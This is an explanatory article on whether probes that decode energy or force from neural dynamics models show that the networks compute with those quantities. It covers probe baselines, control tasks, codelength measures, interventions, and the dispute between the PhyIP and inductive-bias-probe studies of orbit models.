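# Decodable and causally used physical variables inside neural networks

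## The question: does finding energy in a network show that the network computes with it?

A dynamics model is a neural network trained to predict the motion of a physical system. It takes the system's present state, or a run of past states, and outputs the next one. Researchers train such networks on pendulums, orbits, fluids and weather, often because they run faster than conventional simulations, which solve the equations of motion step by step. Researchers usually do not write those equations into the network. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the network's predictions match the recorded motion. Researchers can then measure how well the network predicts, but they cannot easily tell from those numbers how it does so.

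Researchers often train a probe, a much smaller model, to recover a familiar quantity such as energy from the numbers inside a network. The probe often succeeds. This alone doesn't show that the network calculates its predictions from the energy, as a physicist might, because that conclusion takes several steps and each of them can fail.

### Layers, hidden states and next-state training

Write s for the state of the system, as a list of numbers. The network passes s through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights W, adds learned offsets b, and bends each result with a fixed curve such as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. A small network with two such layers computes

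h₁ = tanh(W₁s + b₁),  h₂ = tanh(W₂h₁ + b₂),  ŝ = W₃h₂ + b₃

where ŝ is the predicted next state. The vectors h₁ and h₂ are hidden states: the numbers that the network holds at a given layer while it processes one input. They can be much longer than the input. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, modelled a mass on a spring, whose whole physical state is two numbers, with layers of 200 units each.

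Next-state training compares ŝ with the state that followed. The usual score is the sum of the squared differences, and an optimiser changes the weights in small steps to reduce it. For example, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, simulated 5,000 oscillations of 65 time steps each and trained transformers, networks that take in a whole sequence at once, to predict the next position and velocity from the earlier ones. Such a score does not include energy. If energy turns up in a hidden state, it is there because it helped the prediction or because it accompanied something that did.

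### A mass on a spring

The spring is simple enough to follow by hand. Let q be the distance of the mass from its resting place and p its momentum, the mass m times the velocity. The spring has stiffness k and pulls back with force −kq. The energy is

E = p²/2m + kq²/2

in which the first term is the energy of motion and the second the energy stored in the stretched spring. As the mass swings, each term grows at the other's expense. Their sum stays fixed when there is no friction: position changes at the rate p/m and momentum at the rate −kq, so E changes at the rate (p/m)(−kq) + (kq)(p/m), which is zero. A conserved quantity is a function of the state that, like E, keeps the same value all along a motion. Different motions can have different values.

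Greydanus and colleagues set m = k = 1, and the same choice keeps the arithmetic short. The exact rule for moving the spring forward by a time Δt is then

q′ = q cos Δt + p sin Δt,  p′ = p cos Δt − q sin Δt.

This rule moves the point (q, p) around a circle of radius √(2E) on a plot of p against q. For example, if q = 0.6 and p = 0.8, the energy is (0.36 + 0.64)/2 = 0.5. A quarter of an oscillation later, q = 0.8 and p = −0.6, and the energy is still 0.5.

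E does not appear on the right-hand side of the rule, so a network given q and p can predict the next state perfectly without computing the energy. It could also compute the energy and use it to make the prediction, since E and the position on the circle together determine q and p. An observer cannot tell from good predictions alone which of these a network does, which is why people use probes.

### The linear probe and R²

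A linear probe for energy has the form

Ê = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h), b is an offset and Ê is the probe's estimate. The experimenter freezes the network, runs many states through it, records h for each, and chooses w and b to bring Ê as close as possible to the true energies. The test then uses states that played no part in the fitting. If the probe still recovers E, then E is decodable from that layer.

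The standard measure of success is R², the share of the variation in E for which the probe accounts:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) / (sum of squared distances of E from its mean).

Suppose four test states have energies 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the probe estimates 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The squared errors add up to 0.02. The mean energy is 0.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 0.20, so R² = 1 − 0.02/0.20 = 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always outputs 0.5 scores 0. The score also depends on how widely the energies vary. If the true energies had been 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, errors of the same size would have given an R² of 0.

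Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probes of this kind to 2015 work that looked for grammatical and semantic properties in word vectors. The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted linear classifiers to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In a 50-layer network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer tested.

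A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the layer that feeds it. Alain and Bengio concluded that that fall occurs because later layers arrange the information in a way that is easier for a linear classifier to use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that is present and information that is linearly decodable.

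In the spring example, q and p determine the energy E exactly, yet a linear probe given q and p, with the states spread evenly around each circle, can do no better than predict the average energy, so its R² is zero. The probe fails because E depends on squares, and a weighted sum of q and p cannot produce a square. After a layer of tanh units, the probe can add up curved functions of q and p, and R² can climb close to 1. A low score therefore does not show that the energy is missing. A fairly good score can also occur without training. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

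### From a successful probe to a claim about computation

The inference under examination can be set out in four lines.

1. A probe recovers E from the hidden state, on data kept out of the probe's training.
2. So the hidden state contains E.
3. So the network represents E.
4. So the network computes its prediction from E.

People seldom write it out like this. They report a high R² and say that the network "has learned" energy, which can mean any of the last three lines. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) say that researchers working on learned physics models routinely treat a successful probe as evidence of use, and that this inference is unsound. Belinkov found that early probing work on language largely assumed that models use the information probes find. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they decode a stimulus from brain recordings. *Decoding the Brain* uses the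 name "decoder's dictum" for the principle that if information can be decoded from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it.

**Does the hidden state contain E?** A probe can predict energy from the hidden state even if the network doesn't compute it. If the probe is flexible enough to square and add, it can take q and p from the hidden state and compute the energy itself. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* gives a similar example from biology. A powerful decoder might classify pictures from recordings of the retina, but this would not mean that the retina's main purpose is to classify pictures. The probe can also read a different quantity that happens to vary with energy. Suppose every spring in the data starts at rest from the same stretch A, and only the stiffness k differs. Then E = kA²/2, and a probe that reads only the stiffness gets a perfect R²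 for energy.

Even when neither of these has happened, saying that a layer "contains" E is a weak claim, because it means only that E could be computed from the layer. Any layer that preserves q and p contains E in this sense, and it also contains q³ and the time of the next turning point.

Whether the network represents E depends on what "represent" means, and researchers use the word differently. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use it into three levels. At the most permissive level, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. The middle level requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that a later stage could use, and linear decoding is the usual test of the format. The strictest level requires that the state actually affect what happens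 downstream. Baker and colleagues do not rank the three, since each suits a different kind of research.

The choice of level determines which step of the four-line argument has a gap, because the argument needs two levels at once. On the permissive reading, the step from "contains" to "represents" is trivial, but "represents" then gives no support to the claim about computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a strict definition, on which an activation pattern counts as a representation only if, among other conditions, the model uses the information in it. The last step is then nearly automatic, but a probe result alone does not justify saying that the network represents energy.

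**Does the network compute with E?** Two imaginary networks show how wide the gap can be. Both predict the spring perfectly.

Network A has a hidden state of three numbers: q, p and E. Its output layer applies the exact rule given above to q and p, and its weights on E are zero. Network B has a hidden state of two numbers, E and the angle of the point on its circle. It moves the angle forward by Δt, then converts E and the angle back into q and p. A linear probe recovers energy with R² = 1 from both hidden states, and the two networks make identical predictions.

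Telling the two networks apart requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to a hidden state in the middle of the computation. Both networks start from q = 0.6 and p = 0.8, with a time step of a quarter of an oscillation, and we overwrite the stored energy E = 0.5 with E = 2 before the output layer runs. Network A still predicts q = 0.8 and p = −0.6, because nothing after the hidden state depends on the stored energy. Network B predicts q = 1.6 and p = −1.2, which is the correct motion for a spring with energy 2. A network uses a variable in its computation when changing the encoded value changes the prediction as the physics requires, so only network B uses energy.

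Real networks are harder to test than these two because they have no slot labelled "energy". A value may be spread over hundreds of units or stored several times. If two units each hold a copy of E, a probe can read the first, the second or their average with equal accuracy, while the next layer may use only one copy or neither. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that many equally accurate probes can pick out different directions in the hidden state, and their accuracy does not show which direction, if any, the model uses.

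There is mixed evidence on whether models use the properties that probes find. Belinkov describes two studies of language models that edited hidden states with the help of probes. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) improved a model's handling of subject–verb agreement with such edits and concluded that probes can find features that a model really uses. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties that probes had found and saw that a high probe score did not necessarily go with a large loss in the model's performance. A probe can therefore succeed whether or not the model uses the property it finds. Kantamneni and colleagues, working on oscillators, asked whether an encoded quantity might be "just a meaningless byproduct". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise treating probes as a source of hypotheses,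 to be tested by other means before anyone claims that a model depends on what the probe found.

### What depends on the answer

Whether a network computes with energy matters in practice when the network has to run for a long time, or in conditions that its training data did not cover. Someone who wants tomorrow's forecast from a network that has been right so far may not care how it works.

In a long run, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors build up. Greydanus and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained on the spring drifts to higher or lower energies, and *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of drift over several oscillations. If every step enlarges the circle by one part in a thousand, then after a thousand steps the swing is about 2.7 times too wide and the energy more than seven times too high. A probe could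 read the current energy correctly at each of those steps even as the simulated spring gained energy it should not have.

A high R² for energy also does not establish whether a network's predictions will stay accurate under new conditions. Greydanus and colleagues used springs with energies between 0.2 and 1. Suppose a network has fitted a patchwork of curves to that range and also happens to carry a decodable value of E. Within the range, its predictions and probe score could match those of networks A and B. At an energy of 4, there is no reason to expect its predictions to stay accurate. Networks A and B would both still predict correctly, even though A does not use energy, so a network that ignores energy is not necessarily unreliable. An engineer needs to know which calculation produces the prediction, and a high R² for energy does not show this.

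Liao and Cao provide the most direct evidence that a model can fail even when a probe finds the relevant quantity in it. They trained twelve models on a task with a planted shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in the training data and fails elsewhere. A probe recovered the quantity with R² = 1.00 in all twelve, but six failed when tested outside the training conditions, with an accuracy of 0.14 against 1.00 for the others. The probe result alone could not have identified the six that failed. The task was built for this purpose and was not a working simulator, so the result doesn't show how often learned simulators in actual use have faults of this kind.

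## When a probe computes the law instead of reading it

A probe flexible enough to calculate energy from position and momentum will recover energy whether or not the network computed it. A simpler probe can't do that calculation, but it can miss a quantity that the network encodes in a form the probe can't decode. Language model researchers have argued for years about how flexible a probe should be, and most of their arguments also apply to networks that model springs and fluids.

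### Decodable by which probes?

Let V be the class of probes that an experimenter allows, for example all linear functions of the hidden state h. Energy is decodable from h relative to V if the best probe in V gets a high R² on states not used to fit it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) generalizes this idea by defining the information one variable carries about another relative to the predictors available to extract it. This quantity becomes R² under suitable limits on the predictors, and with no limits it becomes mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. An encrypted message, for example, contains the sender's plans, but a reader with limited computing power can use them only after decryption. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this kind of processing makes existing information more usable without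 adding any.

With m = k = 1, a linear probe on the spring's raw q and p scores 0 for energy whenever the data are symmetric about zero, so that (−q, −p) turns up as often as (q, p). To see why, take the states (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), which both have energy 0.5. A linear probe w₁q + w₂p + b outputs b + d for one and b − d for the other, where d = 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. Its squared errors add up to

(0.5 − b − d)² + (0.5 − b + d)² = 2(0.5 − b)² + 2d²

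so any d other than zero makes the fit worse. The same holds for every such pair. The best linear probe therefore sets both weights to zero and outputs the mean energy. Now let the probe use q² and p² as well. It gives each a weight of ½ and reaches R² = 1, and no network has taken part.

The score also depends on the data. If every spring is at rest, with stretches spread evenly between 1 and 2, a linear probe on q alone gets an R² of 0.99, because q²/2 is nearly a straight line over that range.

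Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses nothing from the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Every accurate spring network has a similar problem. Its last layer turns the hidden state into the next position q′ and momentum p′, and since the motion conserves energy, E = (q′² + p′²)/2. A probe that copies the last layer and applies this formula will recover the energy from any network that predicts well, even one that never computes energy, so the probe's high score confirms only that the network predicts well.

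### Baselines and control tasks

The simplest check is to train the same kind of probe on the network's raw input. A probe with squared terms scores 1 on the raw q and p of the spring, so a score of 1 on the hidden state doesn't show that the network computed anything. A linear probe scores 0 on the raw input, so if it scores 0.95 on a hidden state, the layers in between have done some of the computation.

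*Conditional probing* (2021) refines this comparison by training two probes. One receives the baseline information and the hidden state, and the other receives the baseline with zeros in place of the hidden state. Because both probes have the baseline, a hidden state that only repeats it produces no gain. For a continuous quantity such as energy, the gain is measured in R². *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) divides this gain by the headroom, which is the gap between what the baseline determines about the quantity and what the full input determines. For example, suppose a network receives noisy measurements that determine the energy only up to an R² of 0.8, and the baseline alone gives 0.2. A probe that reaches 0.6 with the baseline and the hidden state has achieved (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or two thirds, of the possible gain.

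Another check uses an untrained copy of the network, since even random layers can make a quantity easier for a linear probe to read. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran this check on ELMo, a language network that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. They kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. A probe for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) was 97.8% accurate on the trained first layer and 95.7% accurate on the random one, so training those layers added only about two points.

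Hewitt and Liang's remedy was the control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. These labels follow no grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units could memorise almost any labelling. It scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task only to 97.2%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

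Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and that a probe can use the word's identity to score well without relying on grammatical information.

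Springs have no words to assign random labels to, so someone who studies dynamics models must decide what the labels should depend on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to choose. Its probes predict which hidden states from a language model's chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control. For springs, the equivalent control would shuffle the energies among motions with the same stiffness. If every spring starts from the same stretch, motions with equal stiffness also have equal energy, so the shuffle changes nothing. The selectivity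 is then zero, which is the correct result for a probe that reads only the stiffness.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues take it to mean that it is unclear whether the probe used the relevant structure or something spurious. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although a different test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the representation may make those labels easy to learn.

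### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov wanted a score that would separate real from random labels without a search for the right size of probe. They asked how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Alice has both the states and the labels, and Bob has only the states. They agree on a type of probe and divide the data into blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on. Alice sends the labels of the first block uncompressed, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total, which Voita and Titov call the online codelength, is

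L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their hidden states)

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Correct, confident predictions cost few bits, so a probe that learns early gives a short code.

For example, if 1,000 spring states are sorted into eight ranges of energy, each uncompressed label takes 3 bits. If a probe learns to predict energy from one network's hidden states after 100 labels, and each later label takes 0.1 bits, the total is 300 + 90 = 390 bits. If a probe on another network needs 500 labels before it improves, and each later label also takes 0.1 bits, the total is 1,500 + 50 = 1,550 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but the second had to do much more of the learning itself.

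A second version, the variational code, adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed for the labels. Training then removes units whose weights add more bits than they save on the labels. On ELMo's first layer, probes that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units shrank to layers of 55 and 35 units for real parts of speech, and 272 and 260 for random labels.

Codelength showed that real labels were easier to decode than random ones, even where accuracy did not. On ELMo's word vectors, below the first layer, the standard probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but sending the random labels took 267 kilobits, against 163 for the real ones. Across the ten probe sizes and designs that Voita and Titov tried on these vectors, accuracy gave the wrong result in eight and codelength in none. Codelength also widened the gap between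 trained and untrained networks. On the first layer, their accuracy differed by two points, but the online code took 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the untrained one.

A short code still doesn't show that the network computed the energy. A quadratic probe on q and p has six weights, and six well-chosen, noise-free states are enough to determine them. Such a probe would give energy a very short code from the raw input alone, so the comparison with raw input remains necessary.

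### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued against restraining probes at all. They took the purpose of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. This is H(T) − H(T|R), the uncertainty about T minus the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe q provides a lower bound:

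I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Here H_q(T|R) is the probe's average loss in bits. A better probe has a lower loss, which moves the bound closer to the true value, so the experimenter should use the best probe available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues called it a false dichotomy to ask whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has learned the task. If any probe can predict the property from the representation, the representation contains information about that property.

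Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks. These tasks give words random labels, so the ideal solver is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. Selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorising, since people learn the words of a language by memorising them.

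They acknowledged an awkward consequence of their argument. Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar, and none is lost if the network gives every sentence its own set of vectors. A perfect probe would then measure a property of language, not of the network. They tested eleven languages, comparing BERT, a large language network, with simple word vectors that ignore context. They estimated that BERT contained more information about parts of speech in only five of the languages. It contained more about grammatical relations in all eleven, but by at most 12%. They accepted that other researchers might really want to measure "ease of extraction", and urged the field to define it properly.

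Pimentel and colleagues therefore measure how much information about energy a hidden state retains, while Hewitt and Liang, and Voita and Titov, measure how much work a probe must do to extract it. For an accurate spring network, we know how much information is retained before training a probe. Measuring it is useful when a layer may have discarded some, and the failure of a strong, well-trained probe there is good evidence of a loss. But showing that a network has converted position and momentum into energy requires a probe that cannot do the conversion itself.

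### A fixed linear probe on simulated gas and stars

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) applied the weak-probe position to dynamics models in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. Their method, PhyIP, freezes a network trained only to predict the next state and fits a linear probe to its hidden states. The probe uses the same weights at every time step because, they reason, a probe whose weights could change between steps could follow the curve of a physical law by itself.

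They tested it on three simulations: a two-dimensional layer of turbulent gas that cools by radiation, the churning outer envelope of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. For each simulation, they used two U-Nets, which compress the state of the gas to a coarse grid and rebuild it, and two Fourier neural operators, which process it as a sum of waves. The probe had to predict the total internal energy of the gas at the next time step. It multiplied the hidden vector at each grid cell by the same weights to estimate that cell's energy, then added up the estimates. The tests covered 39 out-of-distribution sets: nine new cooling rates for the gas layer, three new phases of the supergiant, and 27 new surroundings for the supernova.

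Internò and colleagues support the method with a bound on the probe's error:

mean[(Wh − Δs)²] ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

Here W is the probe's weights, Δs is the change in the physical quantity over one step, and ε is the network's own prediction error. K measures how sharply the quantity curves as a function of the state, and is zero when the quantity is a weighted sum of the state variables. Var(x) is the spread of the states, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and the last term shrinks quickly as the time step Δt gets smaller. The derivation also treats the network's output stage as nearly linear. A fixed linear probe should therefore succeed if the network predicts well and the quantity is close to linear in the state.

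The bound allows a probe to fail even on a network that predicts perfectly. For example, the spring's stored energy, q²/2, has slope q, which averages zero over symmetric data. The fixed probe in the derivation uses this average slope, so it estimates zero change at every step, however well the network predicts. The bound also doesn't imply that the probe must fail when the network predicts badly, although Internò and colleagues read it that way.

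The following table gives the average percentage error in total energy on the out-of-distribution sets, with their headline figures for the linear probe.

| Method | Gas layer | Red supergiant | Supernova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, frozen network | 36.9% | 18.2% | 140.4% |
| Linear regression on raw input | 58.5% | 88.2% | 142.1% |
| Multi-layer probe, frozen network | 37.2% | 19.1% | 125.5% |
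| Last layer retrained | 32.5% | 23.4% | 65.0% |
| Whole network retrained | 41.2% | 21.1% | 18.3% |

The linear probe's estimates correlated with the true energy at 0.83 in the gas layer and 0.91 in the supergiant, compared with 0.32 and 0.25 for regression on the raw input. Internò and colleagues then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces the probe's output from the physical variables. For the gas layer it returned E ≈ 1.48P, where P is the pressure, which is close to the correct law for this gas, E = 1.5P. For the supergiant it returned 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is the density and v is the speed of the gas towards or away from the star's centre. They interpret the extra term as a correction for the energy of the moving gas.

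For the supernova, the networks predicted the next state poorly, the linear probe's correlation was about 0.2 at best, and the formula made no physical sense. Retraining the whole network to output energy raised the correlation to 0.71, and Internò and colleagues conclude that the retraining taught the network something it had not encoded before. This is a good argument against using retraining to measure what a network already contains, but it doesn't establish that the frozen network didn't encode the energy. The supernova's energy comes from a lookup table rather than a simple gas law, so the relation may be too nonlinear for a linear probe. The multi-layer probe reached a correlation of 0.48 on the same frozen network.

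A linear probe's success can show more than a quantity's presence if the same probe fails on the raw input, because the network must then have put the quantity into an easier form. The fluid results are weaker evidence of this than they look. In the gas layer, the target is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the grid, and pressure is one of the network's inputs. A probe with the same form as PhyIP's, applied to the raw pressure, would give the current energy exactly and the next step's energy almost exactly. Internò and colleagues instead fitted a separate weight to every input value (65,536 for four fields on a 128 × 128 grid), using only nine simulation runs. Such a regression can fail because it has too many weights for the data. The supergiant formula is also mostly pressure, so the same doubt applies there.

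The bound makes this worse for the gas layer, because a quantity linear in the state has K = 0. A linear probe should therefore succeed if the network predicts well, whether or not the network represents energy as a separate quantity.

The results also fit the theory less neatly than Internò and colleagues suggest. On the supergiant, the two Fourier operators predicted the next state better than the older U-Net (errors of 0.05 and 0.04 against 0.09), yet the probe's error was over 90% on both operators and 25.6% on the U-Net. Their claim that the probe succeeds when the network predicts well cannot explain that difference. The type of network, or the layer the experimenters chose to read, may have mattered more. The extra term in the supergiant formula is also doubtful. Internal energy excludes the energy of bulk motion, so the term may mean that the probe was partly reading the motion of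 the gas, which varied with the internal energy. Internò and colleagues defend the term by noting that its units are right, but the search penalised formulas with inconsistent units.

The fluid experiments have no untrained-network baseline, random labels or intervention. Network A in the spring example, which stores the energy but gives it no weight in its prediction, would pass PhyIP's test perfectly, even at energies outside its training range. The method can therefore support a claim about the format of the information, but not the claim that a network uses the law to predict. Internò and colleagues also applied the method to a model of planetary orbits, where they dispute another team's negative result.

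### What weak probes miss

A linear probe can miss a quantity that a network stores exactly. If a unit stores the square of a variable w that is as often negative as positive, a linear probe for w gets an R² of 0. A network can also store an angle θ as cos θ and sin θ, as some video models do for the direction of motion. The stored point moves smoothly around the circle, but θ jumps from 180° to −180°, so the best linear probe for θ gets an R² of about 0.61 over the full circle. A linear probe for cos θ and sin θ would get an R² of 1, but the experimenter has to think of probing for them.

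Kantamneni and colleagues designed the Taylor probe for cases where nobody knows the form in advance. It allows curved functions of the variable and keeps the reading of the hidden state linear. For a variable I, it looks for numbers a₁ to aₙ and weights w such that

a₁I + a₂I² + … + aₙIⁿ = w · h + b

Canonical correlation analysis, a standard technique, chooses both sets of numbers together to maximize the correlation between the two sides. If the hidden state stores I², the probe puts most of the weight on a₂ and so detects I².

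The Taylor probe still cannot compute the spring's energy E from raw q and p. Any sum of powers of E has the same value at (q, p) and (−q, −p), while a weighted sum of q and p changes sign, so the two are uncorrelated on data symmetric under that sign flip. A multi-layer probe would also find a stored E², but it could compute the energy from raw q and p too.

Kantamneni and colleagues applied the Taylor probe to 25 small transformers trained to continue sequences of number pairs with y = wx, where each sequence had its own unstated w. Most of the larger transformers encoded w linearly, three showed signs of encoding it as a square, and many of the smaller ones did not encode it at all. Powers of w above the second added almost nothing to the probe's fit. Given one complete pair (x₁, y₁) and a new x₂, a network can compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply it by x₂, but it can also get the correct y₂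 without computing w, by multiplying y₁ by x₂/x₁.

The Taylor probe cannot recover the sign of w from a stored square, and powers of one variable cannot separate that variable from another if the network stores only their product. When Kantamneni and colleagues later studied oscillators, they used only linear probes, because most of the transformers that stored w had stored it linearly. They could therefore have missed any quantity that an oscillator network stored as a square.

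## Reading force out of orbit models: a dispute over method

Two teams have looked for Newton's law of gravitation in the same kind of orbit-predicting network and reached opposite conclusions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues retrained such a network to output gravitational forces, but its outputs fitted no sensible law. Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment with PhyIP, the frozen linear probe they had used on simulated gas and stars. The probe recovered the forces well, and they concluded that retraining had destroyed physics that the network already encoded.

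Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂, a distance r apart, as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. The force pulls the planet straight towards the star. Dividing by the planet's mass gives its acceleration, Gm₂/r², which does not depend on m₁.

### A network that predicts orbits well

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had one star, of between 0.5 and 5 solar masses, and up to ten planets. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another. The network received the planets' positions at one-week intervals in half of the systems and six-month intervals in the other half, and learned to predict the next ones. It treated each coordinate as a choice among 7,000 bins spanning 100 astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Vafa and colleagues also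 tried continuous coordinates, but the bins worked better.

The network predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999. Compared with a rule that assumes the planets don't move, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

Many different calculations could produce predictions this good, so Vafa and colleagues tested how the network learns something new. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend limited data in one way instead of another. For example, a straight line and a wave can pass through the same three points and disagree everywhere else, and a learner's bias determines which of them it picks. The inductive bias probe tests whether a network extends new data according to a given physical theory. Despite its name, it doesn't keep the network frozen, as an ordinary probe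 does. It works as follows:

1. Choose the state that the network ought to be using. For an orbit, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which together determine the future path.
2. Make many small datasets in which the target is a simple function of that state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and the target in each dataset was a different weighted sum of the state variables.
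3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new target with all of its weights free to change.
4. Run the copies on other trajectories and record their outputs.
5. Fit a simple model, the oracle, that receives the true state directly, and compare how far apart the two models' outputs are for the same pairs of trajectories.

If the network extrapolates from the state, two trajectories in nearly the same state should get nearly the same output on any new task. The orbit network failed this test, because its copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

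Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true force vectors, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from about 10,000 systems of one star and one planet, and ran symbolic regression on its outputs for five samples of test systems. Each sample gave a different formula. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. When an oracle with access to the true state made the predictions, symbolic regression returned Newton's law for all five samples.

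That oracle was a nearest-neighbour model, which averaged the forces from the two training examples whose states were most similar to the new one. It contained no law of gravitation, yet symbolic regression extracted one from its outputs. A correct formula therefore shows that the predicted forces are accurate, whatever method produced them. The strange formulas likewise show that the fine-tuned network's forces were inaccurate, but they don't show that the original network predicted orbits with five different laws.

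### What the frozen probe found

Internò and colleagues trained a transformer of the same size on the same kind of data and tested several methods on 50 out-of-distribution sets.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Multi-layer probe, frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe with new weights at each time step | 0.96 | 12.1% |
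| Linear probe on raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Last layer retrained | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The linear probe did best about three-quarters of the way through the network, at block 9 (a block is a group of layers that a transformer repeats). In earlier blocks, the multi-layer probe did better than the linear one, which suggests that the network gradually puts force into a form that a linear probe can read. Internò and colleagues chose block 9 by its score on the 50 test sets, so 0.91 is probably a little too high.

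Internò and colleagues then compared the network before and after fine-tuning, one block at a time. Fine-tuning changed the weights of the first five blocks by less than 2% and those of blocks 5 to 10 by about 10%. The similarity score between hidden states before and after fine-tuning stayed near 1 in the early blocks and fell below 0.2 in the later ones. Among the 20% of units whose weights had changed most, they also found the unit that correlated best with each physical quantity. The best correlation fell by about 0.15 for speed and for distance from the star, but did not fall for mass.

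They argue that the fine-tuning data were too narrow. Every example came from a system with a star of one solar mass, whereas the original training had covered many masses. A model can fit such data without the general relation between distance, speed and force, so fine-tuning can overwrite that relation with a shortcut that works for stars of that mass.

Symbolic regression on the frozen probe's output gave a best formula of 0.1/r² plus a term made of sines, which Internò and colleagues count as recovering the inverse-square law. This is generous, because the formula does not multiply 1/r² by the star's mass, as it should. Another of their candidate formulas, F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. The probe also had trouble with some real planets, with a correlation of only about 0.4 for Venus and a percentage error of about 70% for Uranus. The fine-tuned network did worse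 overall and had a correlation of about −0.9 for Jupiter.

### Did fine-tuning erase the force?

Internò and colleagues make a good case that fine-tuning can damage what it is supposed to measure. If force is easy to read from a network before fine-tuning but the fine-tuned network cannot predict it, the failure doesn't show that the original network didn't represent force. Their explanation of why this particular network failed is less convincing.

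The best single unit's correlation fell by 0.15, which is a modest change to call erasure. Speed may still have been easy to read from many units together. The comparison also selected the units that had changed most, which makes a fall more likely.

Our solar system has only one star mass, which explains why a network fine-tuned on it might fail on other stars. It doesn't explain the original failure, because Vafa and colleagues tested their solar-system model on other points of the same eight orbits, around the same Sun. Their five strange formulas came from an experiment with thousands of different stars, and the 100 small datasets of the inductive bias probe were also random samples.

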